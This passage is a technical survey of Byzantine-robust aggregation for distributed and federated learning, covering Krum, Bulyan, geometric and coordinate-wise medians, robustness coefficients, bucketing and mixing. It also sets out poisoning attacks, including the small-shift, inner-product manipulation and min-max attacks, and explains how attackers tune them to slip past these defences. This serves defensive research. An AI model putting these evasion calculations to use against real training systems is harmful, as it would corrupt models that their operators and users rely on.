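No formula gives the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it. *FedReFT* (2025), a method for fine-tuning models across many clients, uses an algorithm that Weiszfeld published in 1937. It starts from any estimate z, replaces it with an average that weights each vector by 1 divided by its distance from z, and repeats. In the example, the plain average is −2.13, and three steps from there give −0.51, 0.34 and 0.69, on the way to 0.9. The third estimate is so close to the honest value 0.7 that this value's weight in the next step is very large. If an estimate landed exactly on a vector, the algorithm would divide by zero.

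Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, avoid this by never dividing by less than a small constant, 10⁻⁶ in their experiments. They chose Weiszfeld's algorithm because federated learning often uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the weighted average of the updates but no individual update. The server therefore cannot compute Krum's distances or sort values, but it can run a Weiszfeld step, which is a weighted average. The server sends out its current estimate, each device calculates its own weight, and the protocol returns the new estimate. Pillutla and colleagues found three to five steps sufficient and used three, which triples the communication. *FedSECA* (2024) also uses three steps when it tests the method.

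The scheme relies on devices to report their weights honestly. Pillutla and colleagues exclude devices that lie during aggregation from their threat model, and state that no rule built from secure averages can withstand them. Each secure average is a linear combination that a single lying device can control. The method therefore protects against false updates but not against fully Byzantine workers.

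Within that limit, the results depended on the kind of corruption. In one test, the corrupted devices sent models designed to reverse the average. Federated averaging diverged in almost every setting, while training with the geometric median converged. In another test, the corrupted devices trained on photographic negatives of handwritten characters or on Shakespeare's text spelled backwards. The geometric median helped a linear model, but neural networks did about as well with plain averaging.

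### Majority vote on signs

A more drastic way to limit an attacker's influence is to ignore the size of gradient entries. In a sign-based majority vote, each worker sends only a plus or a minus for each parameter, and the server moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the direction opposite to the majority sign. In the example, the vote is five to two for plus, and a Byzantine worker's entry of −10 would count the same as −0.1.

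This needs only one bit per parameter from each worker, and the server's work is proportional to nd. Any minority of attackers loses the vote if the honest workers agree. Where the true gradient is close to zero, sampling noise gives some honest workers the wrong sign, and they vote with the attackers. If two of the five honest workers were wrong, two attackers would win by four to three. The fixed step also discards useful information, because a parameter moves equally far whether its gradient is large or tiny.

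### A large error in one coordinate

Krum and the geometric median both rely on the distance between whole vectors. El Mhamdi and colleagues observed that a small disagreement in every coordinate can produce the same distance as a large disagreement in one. Honest gradients differ slightly in every coordinate. If each of the d coordinates has standard deviation σ, the distance between honest gradients is on the order of √d·σ, and an attacker can put a deviation of that size into a single coordinate.

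Take a model with a million parameters, where each coordinate of an honest vector has standard deviation σ = 0.001. Each honest vector is about √1,000,000 · 0.001 = 1 from the true gradient, and the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2. A false vector that is wrong by γ in one coordinate and correct in all the others has a squared distance of about 1 + γ² from each honest vector. If γ = 1, it is no farther from the honest vectors than they are from one another, even though its error in that coordinate is a thousand times the standard deviation.

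Colluding attackers can go further with Krum. Suppose two of seven workers send identical false vectors. Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. For a false vector, these are 0 for its copy and 1 + γ² for each of two honest vectors, or 2 + 2γ² in total. An honest vector with three honest neighbours scores about 6, so Krum selects a false vector if γ is less than √2 (about 1.41). The same calculation for the smallest permitted number of workers, n = 2f + 3, gives a limit of √f · √d · σ. This agrees with the estimate of El Mhamdi and colleagues that the margin grows with √f as well as √d.

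The geometric median has the same weakness, although it does not select a single vector. If the two attackers place their vectors far out along one axis, the five honest vectors balance the attackers' combined pull of 2 when the output is wrong by f√d·σ/√(n(n − 2f)), which is 0.44 here. This error is smaller than Krum's but still hundreds of times σ.

The coordinate-wise median prevents this attack because it stays among the middle honest values in every coordinate. However, its errors can accumulate across coordinates. If the noise is normally distributed, two attackers among seven can shift the median by about 0.5σ in every coordinate at once. Over a million coordinates, these shifts make a vector of length 0.5, about as long as the error in the geometric median. Distance-based rules limit the total error but let an attacker concentrate it in a few coordinates.

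### "Convergence is not enough"

El Mhamdi and colleagues turned this observation into an attack on three rules: Krum, "GeoMed" and a rule that averages the tightest cluster of n − f vectors. In each round, the attackers took the mean of the honest gradients and searched for the largest γ they could add to one coordinate and still have the rule accept the vector. All of them then sent that vector. "GeoMed" here is the medoid, the submitted vector with the smallest sum of distances to the others. It is easier to compute than the true geometric median, but Xie and colleagues note that it is not Byzantine resilient.

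On MNIST, with a network of about 80,000 parameters, 27 of the 57 workers attacked Krum and the medoid for the first 50 rounds and then stopped. Neither model recovered in the next 950 rounds. On CIFAR-10, 18 of 39 workers attacked throughout. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was 33% lower than without an attack, and the medoid had not produced a useful model. The tightest-cluster rule preserved accuracy in both experiments, but it has to examine so many subsets that El Mhamdi and colleagues could test it with only 11 workers.

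"The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium" summarised the problem as "convergence is not enough". Krum's guarantee concerns only the size of the gradient, and a neural network's loss has many points where the gradient is close to zero but the model is poor. A large error in one parameter can push the model into a region of bad solutions, where ordinary gradient descent then settles. Training still converges, as guaranteed, but the resulting model classifies images badly.

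The paper describes the adversary's goal as preventing a satisfactory result, which it defines as accuracy comparable to that of training without Byzantine workers. This is untargeted poisoning, which lowers main-task accuracy, rather than a backdoor attack.

The paper claims that a single Byzantine worker could do this to any known rule, but these experiments do not establish this, because nearly half the workers in them were Byzantine. The step size also mattered. In a later MNIST test with 9 attackers among 39 workers, Krum and the medoid failed with an initial step size of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, although training was slower.

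In a follow-up paper, *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) argued that the attack might require too much computation for ordinary attackers. They estimated 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 workers and a billion parameters, if the attacker needs the most harmful acceptable vector to a precision of 10⁻⁹. But this requirement is weak protection, because an attacker can settle for a slightly smaller γ and, as the 2018 paper notes, can estimate the mean from its own data without seeing the honest gradients.

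### Bulyan's two steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan as a remedy. It combines a distance-based rule with a coordinate-wise one. To tolerate f Byzantine workers, it requires n ≥ 4f + 3 workers in total, so tolerating two takes at least eleven.

1. The server runs a resilient rule such as Krum on the n vectors, sets the winner aside and repeats this on the rest until it has n − 2f vectors.
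2. In each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected vectors and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

With eleven workers and f = 2, the server selects seven vectors and averages three values per coordinate. Suppose both false vectors survive the selection, each with a value of 10 in the coordinate under attack. Krum could accept such vectors in a model with a few thousand parameters. The five selected honest workers might have values of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 in that coordinate. The median of all seven values is 1.1, the three values closest to it are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and the output is their average, 1.0.

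The second step works because at least n − 3f of the selected vectors are honest, and the average uses only n − 4f values. A false value can therefore be included only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value that is left out. The median lies within the range of the honest values because false vectors make up less than half of the selection.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of Bulyan's output differs from any honest worker's value by O(σ/√d) in expectation. Their σ is the deviation of the whole gradient vector, written √d·σ above, so σ/√d is the typical deviation in a single coordinate. In the model with a million parameters, the permitted error falls from about 1 to about 0.001. The proof assumes that honest workers' gradients vary by roughly the same amount in every coordinate. An attacker can shift a parameter further if honest workers disagree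 more about it.

The 2018 description has a small inconsistency. Krum needs 2f + 3 vectors, but when the server selects n − 2f vectors, only 2f + 1 remain for the last selection. In the 2019 paper, the server selects n − 2f − 2 vectors, which leaves exactly 2f + 3. With eleven workers, the server selects five vectors and uses their median without further averaging.

### What Bulyan costs

In tests with 9 attackers among 39 workers, Bulyan reached the same accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as averaging only the honest gradients. Its main drawback is the limited number of attackers it can tolerate.

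| Rule | Requirement | Largest f with 100 workers | Server's time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | n > 2f | 49 | O(nd) on average |
| Geometric median, to relative precision ε | n > 2f | 49 | O(nd · log³(1/ε)) |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 48 | O(n²d) |
| Bulyan with Krum | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 | O(n²d) |

Bulyan takes about as long as Krum, despite the repeated selection, because the server can compute the distances once and reuse them. It also discards much of what honest workers send. With 100 workers and f = 20, each coordinate of the output is an average of only 20 values. When El Mhamdi and colleagues ran Bulyan with no attackers but with f set to 9, training was noticeably slower than with averaging when each worker used very small batches. The difference became minor at 24 images per worker on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

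The 2019 paper reduces this loss with Multi-Bulyan. Each time the server selects a vector, it also computes the Multi-Krum average of the remaining vectors, and it uses these averages in the final step. The paper estimates that without attackers, Multi-Bulyan trains about (n − 2f)/n times as fast as plain averaging, or 60% as fast with 100 workers and f = 20.

"The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium" defines "strong" Byzantine resilience, which requires both convergence and an output within O(1/√d) of an honest gradient in every coordinate. An attacker can still use the permitted error in all d coordinates at once, in any direction it chooses.

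## What the robustness guarantees promise

The guarantees described so far are hard to compare. Krum's concerns the expected direction of the output, Bulyan's the error in each coordinate, and the trimmed mean's the distance between the finished model and the best one. Most of them also assume that all honest workers draw their data from one distribution. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues proposed a criterion called (f, κ)-robustness, which many of these rules satisfy and which allows the honest workers' data to differ.

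### One criterion for many rules

Let n workers send the vectors V₁, …, Vₙ, and let f be less than n/2. Take any group S of n − f workers, and write V̄ for the average of that group's vectors. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set of vectors and every such group,

‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²,

where the sum runs over the workers in S. The left side is the squared distance from the rule's output to the group's average. The right side is the group's variance multiplied by κ, the robustness coefficient. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server does not know which n − f workers are honest. Whoever they are, they form one of the groups, so the output is close to their average if they agree closely with one another.

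In the example with seven workers, the honest values 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 have an average of 1.02 and a variance of 0.0536. When both attackers sent 0.6, Krum output 0.7. Its squared error is 0.1024, or 1.91 times the variance, so Krum's κ for seven workers and f = 2 is at least 1.91. For the plain average, the attack with two copies of −10 gives a ratio of about 185, and more distant vectors raise it without limit, so the plain average has no finite κ.

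Unlike (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, the criterion involves no probabilities and does not require the gradient to be large compared with the spread of the honest vectors. An earlier criterion, called resilient averaging in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), had the same advantages but limited the error to a multiple of the largest distance between two honest vectors. One unusual honest worker among 90 can make that distance very large, while the variance averages that worker's squared deviation with those of the other 89.

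The criterion still allows a large error in a single coordinate, because the variance is summed over all d coordinates. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the total variance is 1, so a rule with κ = 0.125 may be wrong in one coordinate by √0.125, or about 0.35, which is about 350 times that coordinate's standard deviation.

### From one round to a whole training run

Allouah and colleagues derive a convergence theorem from this criterion. Let ℓ be the honest workers' average loss, with each worker's loss measured on its own training data. The theorem makes two assumptions about these losses:

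- The gradient of ℓ changes by at most L times the distance that the parameters move.
- The variance of the honest workers' gradients never exceeds G², the limit on heterogeneity introduced earlier.

In each of T rounds, honest workers send the gradient on all their data, and the server aggregates the gradients with an (f, κ)-robust rule and takes a step of size 1/L. At the end, it returns the model x̂ at which the aggregate was shortest. By the theorem,

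‖∇ℓ(x̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (ℓ(x₀) − ℓ\*) / T,

where x₀ is the starting model and ℓ\* is the lowest value that ℓ can approach.

A short calculation explains the form of this bound. Write g for the gradient of ℓ at the current model and R for the aggregate. The honest gradients have a variance of at most G², so ‖R − g‖² ≤ κG². The smoothness assumption then implies that a step of −R/L changes the loss by at most

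(‖R − g‖² − ‖g‖²) / 2L.

The loss therefore falls whenever ‖g‖² is greater than κG², whatever the Byzantine workers send. Summing over T rounds bounds the average ‖g‖² by κG² + 2L(ℓ(x₀) − ℓ\*)/T. The constants in the theorem are larger because the server cannot observe g and must choose a model by the length of R instead.

The second term in the theorem vanishes as training continues, while the first remains as an error floor. The theorem bounds the squared length of the gradient of the honest workers' average training loss. It does not bound the loss, the accuracy on new data or the loss of any single worker. The gradient can also be short at a poor model, as El Mhamdi and colleagues showed with their attack on Krum. Because the loss is an average over all honest data, the theorem does not restrict how the model treats a small set of inputs, and backdoors exploit this.

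In practice, workers usually compute gradients on small batches. For this case, Allouah and colleagues add worker momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its past gradients. They prove that the expected squared gradient is at most 36κG² plus terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. Sampling noise affects only how long training takes, while differences between the workers' data leave a permanent error. If the data are homogeneous, G is zero and that error disappears, even for a rule with a large κ.

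### How small κ can be

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that 90 of 100 workers send 0 and ten send 1, with f = 10. The 90 who sent 0 may be the honest workers. Their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite κ must output 0. But the ten attackers may instead be among those who sent 0, which would make the ten who sent 1 honest. The honest average is then 10/90, or 0.11, and the honest variance is 0.099. The output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0123, which is 0.125 times the variance. For general n and f, the same argument gives f/(n − 2f).

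Any number larger than a valid κ is also valid, so a proof that a rule is (f, κ)-robust does not show how good the rule is. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ\* as the smallest κ for which the inequality always holds, and prove upper and lower bounds on it. Their upper bound for Krum is

κ\* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f).

The proof is much simpler than the 2017 proof. Let a vector's score be its average squared distance to the n − f nearest vectors, counting itself as one of them.

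1. The average score of the honest vectors is at most the average squared distance between two of them, which is twice their variance. Krum picks the lowest score, so the winner's score is also at most twice the variance.
2. The winner's n − f nearest vectors and the n − f honest vectors have at least n − 2f members in common.
3. The server's error is at most the distance from the winner to any shared vector plus the distance from that vector to the honest mean. Averaged over the shared vectors, the squares of these two distances are at most 2 and 1 times the honest variance, each multiplied by (n − f)/(n − 2f). Adding their square roots and squaring the sum gives the bound.

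With n = 100 and f = 10, the bound is 5.83 · 90/80, or about 6.56. The 2023 bound was 6.75.

Multi-Krum's bound also depends on m, the number of vectors the server averages. With 100 workers and f = 10, the bound stays at 6.56 until m reaches 39, then falls to 2.62 at m = 90. At most ten of those 90 vectors can be Byzantine, so averaging dilutes their error. Bareilles and colleagues also give an example that sets a lower limit on Multi-Krum's worst-case error. Ten workers send −1, eighty send 0 and ten send 0.99. Multi-Krum drops the ten that sent −1 and outputs 0.11. If the ten that sent 0.99 are the attackers, the honest average is −0.11, so the error is twice what it would be if the rule had output 0. As the attackers' value approaches 1, the ratio of squared error to the variance of the honest vectors approaches 0.5, four times the universal minimum.

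The following bounds are for n = 100 and f = 10. Those for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues. No rule can have a bound below 0.125.

| Rule | κ\* is at least | κ\* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Geometric median | 0.125 | 5.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.125 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |

The trimmed mean has a better worst case than Krum here, because its upper bound is below Krum's lower bound. The bounds do not show whether its worst case is also better than Multi-Krum's. Bareilles and colleagues have not determined the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the medians.

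### Why heterogeneity sets a limit

A better rule can lower κ, but no algorithm can remove the error floor. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and ten of 100 workers are Byzantine. Ninety workers send gradients of the loss w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. The other ten send gradients of (w + 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = −1.

If those ten are the attackers, the best model for the honest workers is w = 0. If they are honest workers with unusual data, the attackers are among the other ninety and imitate their neighbours, and the honest workers' average loss is lowest at w = −0.11. The server receives the same messages in both cases, in every round, so no algorithm can find the right answer in both, even with more rounds or more exact gradients. The safest choice is the midpoint, w = −0.056, where the squared gradient is 0.0031 in either case.

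Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that when heterogeneity is bounded, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n) · G². A rule with κ of order f/n therefore achieves the best possible floor, up to a constant factor. The trimmed mean does so as long as f stays well below n/2. Krum and the medians do not, because their κ stays above a constant even when f is a tiny fraction of n.

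The assumption itself fails for some simple problems. Suppose half the honest workers have the gradient w and the other half 3w, as can happen when they fit a line through the origin to different data. The mean gradient is 2w, and every worker differs from it by w, so the disagreement grows without limit as w grows. No fixed G covers this. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call the earlier lower bounds "essentially vacuous" for heterogeneous data for this reason. They replace the constant G² with

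G² + B² · ‖∇ℓ‖²,

which lets the disagreement grow with the mean gradient. In the example, G = 0 and B² = 1/4. They also ran a test in which each honest worker held a single data point that differed from all the others. Robust training succeeded, a result the old assumption could not explain and the new one covers.

The new assumption reduces the number of attackers that any algorithm can withstand. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, state the lower bound as

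‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ (G²/4) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f),

and no guarantee is possible if f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). With B = 0, this threshold is the familiar one half, and the bound equals the 0.0031 of the example with 100 workers. With B² = 1, it falls to a third, and with B² = 8 to a tenth. A federated system can therefore be beyond help even when a large majority of its workers are honest.

The floor disappears if G = 0, meaning that a single model is optimal for every honest worker. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this can happen with overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit all the training data. They prove that training can then reach an exact optimum despite the Byzantine workers, if the remaining heterogeneity is mild.

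### Mixing the updates first

The permitted error is a multiple of the honest variance, so the server can try to reduce this variance before it aggregates. Karimireddy and colleagues show why this is needed with an example in which an odd number of workers alternately hold +1 and −1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all output +1 or −1, even with no attackers.

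Their remedy, bucketing, has three steps.

1. The server shuffles the updates at random and divides them into small buckets of equal size.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies the aggregation rule to the bucket averages.

With buckets of two, about half the averages in the example are 0, a quarter are +1 and a quarter are −1, and all three rules output 0. The variance among honest bucket averages falls by a factor equal to the bucket size. But one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket's average, so the Byzantine share can rise by the same factor. With ten attackers among 100 workers, buckets of two leave up to ten bad averages among 50 (20%), and buckets of four up to ten among 25 (40%). Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem for Krum requires a Byzantine share below a quarter after bucketing, so it doesn't cover buckets of four here. The medians can handle any share below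 one half.

With a suitable bucket size, the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median is on the order of f/n times the honest variance, which is the best possible order. But this is an average over random shuffles, and the error for a particular shuffle can be much larger.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, has no random step. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, and applies the rule to these averages. In the example with seven workers, two of which send −10, the five vectors nearest to any honest vector are the five honest ones. Each honest vector therefore becomes the honest mean, 1.02, and Krum outputs exactly that value. The benefit is smaller when the attackers' vectors are close to the honest ones. If both attackers send 0.6, mixing moves Krum's output only from 0.7 to 0.76.

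Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

This is of the order of f/n for any rule whose κ stays bounded, which is the optimal order, but the constant 8 matters in practice. With n = 100 and f = 10, the formula gives 6.72, which does not improve on Krum's 6.56. With f = 1, it lowers the coefficient from 5.89 to 0.56, still far above the minimum of 0.01.

In experiments, mixing helped much more than the bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very heterogeneous data. They tried five attacks on each rule and recorded the highest test accuracy that training reached. The accuracies under the most harmful attack, in per cent, were:

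| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Averaging without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy, so even the best combination was 19 percentage points lower. The median and the trimmed mean have the same accuracy with bucketing because there are so few bucket averages that trimming leaves only the middle one.

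Without mixing, the accuracy ranking of the rules does not match the ranking of their coefficients. For n = 17 and f = 4, the proved bound is 3.9 for the trimmed mean and 8.3 for the geometric median, but the geometric median was 30 points more accurate. Mixing also greatly improved the trimmed mean, although that rule was already order-optimal in theory. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain this. A coefficient describes how a rule performs on the worst possible input, and an attack that produces this input for one rule may be harmless against another.

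Mixing takes O(n²d) time, about as long as Krum.

### Choosing f

All these results assume that the server knows f or an upper bound on it. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the server assumes f̂ Byzantine workers but the true number is f.

If f̂ is too small, the guarantee can fail completely. With the trimmed mean, for example, if f̂ + 1 attackers send enormous values, trimming leaves one of those values in the average. Chen, Zhang and Huang construct losses for which training then diverges from any starting point. The medians do not have this problem because they do not use f̂.

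If f̂ is too large, the guarantee holds but becomes weaker. A rule that withstands f̂ attackers has to ignore any f̂ workers who disagree with the rest, even when they are honest. Its κ is therefore at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

With 100 workers and ten attackers, this minimum is 0.125 for f̂ = 10, 0.29 for f̂ = 20 and 0.80 for f̂ = 40. Chen, Zhang and Huang show that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of it. The result also applies to the medians, which withstand up to 49 attackers whether or not the operator needs this. They therefore avoid the risk of underestimating f, but setting f̂ = 49 raises their lower bound in the table for 100 workers from 0.125 to 1.20, the same as Krum's.

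Chen, Zhang and Huang tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, each of which took 49 or 98 local steps per round. The Byzantine clients sent random vectors. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Assumed f̂ | No attackers, very heterogeneous data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very heterogeneous data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
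| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Random guessing would score 10%. Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined training with very heterogeneous data and nearly did so with similar data. Assuming seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by only 2 points with similar data but by 22 with very heterogeneous data. The attack was crude, and a subtler one might do less damage when f̂ is slightly too small, because its vectors would be less extreme.

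Federated learning makes f̂ harder to choose, because the server samples different clients in each round, so the number of attackers varies. Suppose a tenth of a large population is Byzantine and the server samples 20 clients per round. The average sample contains two attackers, but about a third contain more. With f̂ = 5, the server would still underestimate the number in about 11 of every 1,000 rounds. With f̂ = 9, the largest value possible, this would happen in fewer than one round in 100,000. But in a typical round with two attackers, the minimum κ would be 1 with f̂ = 9, compared with 0.125 with f̂ = 2.

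Chen, Zhang and Huang cite a 2024 convergence result for sampled clients. It requires the server to assume a larger Byzantine share in each sample than in the whole population. An operator who does not know the population's share can only guess a safe value. If attackers can easily register many clients, the share may also change during training.

### Aggregation error as an inexact gradient

Gaucher and colleagues simplify the analysis by treating the server as if it had no Byzantine workers at all, only a faulty instrument for measuring the gradient of ℓ. The measurement R satisfies

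‖R − ∇ℓ‖² ≤ κG² + κB² · ‖∇ℓ‖².

The first term is an absolute error, which remains even when the gradient is zero, and the second is a relative error, which shrinks with the gradient. The inequality follows directly from (f, κ)-robustness and the assumption about heterogeneity. Mathematicians have long studied gradient descent with such errors, and their theorems apply here.

For a strongly convex loss whose curvature is everywhere at least μ, one of these theorems shows that the loss approaches its minimum up to an error of at most

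κG² / (μ(1 − κB²)),

provided that κB² is less than 1. The condition shows how much heterogeneity each rule can tolerate. With 100 workers and f = 10, a rule that reached the minimum κ of 0.125 would converge for any B² below 8, which is exactly the limit for all algorithms. The proved bound for Multi-Krum guarantees convergence only for B² below 0.38, and the one for Krum only below 0.15.

The agreement at B² = 8 is informative because an algorithm might have done better by using more than the size of the aggregation error, for example by tracking which workers had behaved suspiciously in earlier rounds. Gaucher and colleagues show that when workers send exact gradients, this cannot improve the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. They add that when workers send noisy gradients from random batches, the server does need to use more than the error's size to achieve the best possible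 error.

Gaucher and colleagues also use the new formulation to design faster methods. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, which accelerated methods can reduce to the order of √(L/μ). One such method provably keeps the same error floor as ordinary descent if the relative error κB² is at most of the order of √(μ/L). If L/μ is 100, the method needs about a tenth as many rounds, but the relative error it can tolerate falls from about 1 to about 0.1. Earlier analyses of accelerated methods required a relative error of about 0.01 or less. The faster method suits systems with few attackers or similar data across workers, and its guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

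## Untargeted attacks that stay within the honest spread

Robust aggregation limits the error that f Byzantine workers can cause to a multiple of the honest spread, but attackers can do serious harm within that limit. They send vectors that resemble slightly unusual honest updates and push in the same wrong direction every round. They aim to lower the model's accuracy, which is what Krum and its successors were designed to prevent.

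### A small shift in every coordinate

Baruch and colleagues devised a simple attack of this kind. The colluding workers compute honest updates on their own data and use them to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate. They then all send the same vector, with the value μ + zσ in each coordinate. If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, the updates of ten colluding workers are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.3σ.

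The attackers want the largest z that the server will still accept. Suppose they control 24 of 50 workers and the server takes the median of each coordinate. A majority is 26, so they need two honest workers whose values lie further out than theirs to make the median a false value. Baruch and colleagues therefore take the point below which 48/50, or 96%, of a normal distribution lies, which gives z = 1.75.

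This calculation slightly overstates z, because only 26 of the 50 values are honest. On average, about one of 26 honest values lies beyond 1.75σ, and the chance of two or more is only 28%. Dividing by the 26 honest workers instead gives z ≈ 1.43. The difference hardly affects the attack, since 24 false values near the top of the list push the median up to the highest honest values with either z.

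Krum is even easier to defeat. Suppose ten of 51 workers collude and send the same false vector with z = 1. In units of dσ², the squared distance between two honest vectors is 2, and the squared distance from a false vector to an honest one is 1 + z², which is also 2. Krum scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. An honest vector scores 78, but a false one scores 60 because nine of its neighbours are identical to it, so Krum selects a false vector. If z is below 1, the false vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, and a single attacker is enough.

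Bulyan was meant to stop large errors in single coordinates, but here every coordinate has only a small error. Its first step can also increase the proportion of false vectors. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, Krum selects 27 vectors, which can include all 12 false ones. The proportion of false vectors then rises from 24% to 44% before the second step.

### Why plain averaging did best

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, with a network of about a million parameters that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. A fifth of the 51 workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The reported falls in accuracy must be relative, because accuracy cannot fall 66 percentage points from 59.6%. The last column gives the accuracy calculated from each fall.

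| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The order follows from how far each rule lets the model move. Averaging dilutes the false vectors with all the honest ones, so the result shifts by 0.2σ. The trimmed mean in this test averages the values nearest the median. It keeps the false values and drops honest ones on the other side of the median, which shifts the result by about 0.5σ if the honest values are normally distributed. Krum outputs a false vector, so its result shifts by the full 1σ.

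A separate test supports this explanation. Baruch and colleagues made every worker add the same shift and averaged the results. A shift of 0.5σ lowered accuracy to 28.4%, and 1σ lowered it to 20.9%, close to the result for Krum.

Even with only 5% of the workers corrupt, accuracy under Krum fell by a third. But an operator cannot solve this by returning to averaging, because one attacker can control an average completely. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers who do not know which aggregation rule is in use can assign one worker to attack the average and have the rest make the small shift. Baruch and colleagues also used the same range of undetected shifts to plant backdoors.

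### Reversing the direction of the step

The small shift does not have to oppose the gradient. *Fall of Empires* (2019) describes a more direct attack, inner-product manipulation, that defeats Krum and the coordinate-wise median. It aims to make the inner product between the aggregate and the true gradient negative, so that the server steps in a direction that increases the loss. The attackers send −ε times the honest mean, for some positive ε.

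An attack on plain averaging needs a large ε. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average changes sign only if ε exceeds the ratio of honest workers to attackers. A small ε works better against a robust rule because it keeps the false vectors near the centre of the noisy honest ones.

Suppose five honest workers send −1.0, −0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7 for one parameter. Their mean is 0.4 and their median is 0.5. Two attackers choose ε = 0.1 and each send −ε times the honest mean, which is −0.04. The median of the seven values is now −0.04, and Krum also outputs −0.04. The plain average is 0.27, which still has the same sign as the honest mean.

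The attack exploits guarantees that bound only the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. If the bound is larger than the gradient's length, an aggregate can satisfy it and still point the wrong way. Krum's theorem excludes this case by requiring the gradient to be long compared with the honest spread, but this requirement usually fails as training approaches a minimum.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* writes both attacks as the estimated mean plus ζ · a. For the small shift, a is the negative of the vector of standard deviations. For inner-product manipulation, a is the negative of the mean, so with ζ = 1.1 the attackers send −0.1 times the mean.

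### Attacks fitted to a known rule

Attackers who know the aggregation rule can run it themselves before they send anything. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned the search for a harmful vector into an optimisation problem and solved it for four robust methods. In outline, the attackers want to maximise

‖F(V′, …, V′, honest updates) − honest mean‖,

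where V′ is the false vector that all of them send.

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attack by Fang and colleagues takes only the sign of each coordinate of the honest mean and reverses it. The false vector is the vector of reversed signs multiplied by a number γ, chosen so that the rule still accepts the result. In a stronger attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, the false vector is the honest mean plus γ times a direction chosen to suit the data, and the attackers look for the largest γ that the rule accepts. Fang and colleagues also adapted two defences against data poisoning to counter their own attack. One worked well in some cases, but neither was reliable.

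Attackers can use a similar search without knowing the aggregation rule. In the min-max attack, as Yue and colleagues describe it, they choose the largest γ that keeps the false vector's distance from every honest vector within the largest distance between any two honest vectors. When the noise is equal and independent in all coordinates, this allows a displacement of about √d · σ. If the attackers spread it evenly, each coordinate shifts by one standard deviation, as in the small-shift attack with z = 1.

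### Why a rule without memory fails

A bias that looks harmless in one round can outweigh the honest workers' errors over many rounds. If ten of 51 workers shift by σ and the server averages, the bias is about 0.2σ per round and 20σ after 100 rounds. The honest workers' errors point in random directions and partly cancel, so they add up to only about 1.3σ over the same 100 rounds.

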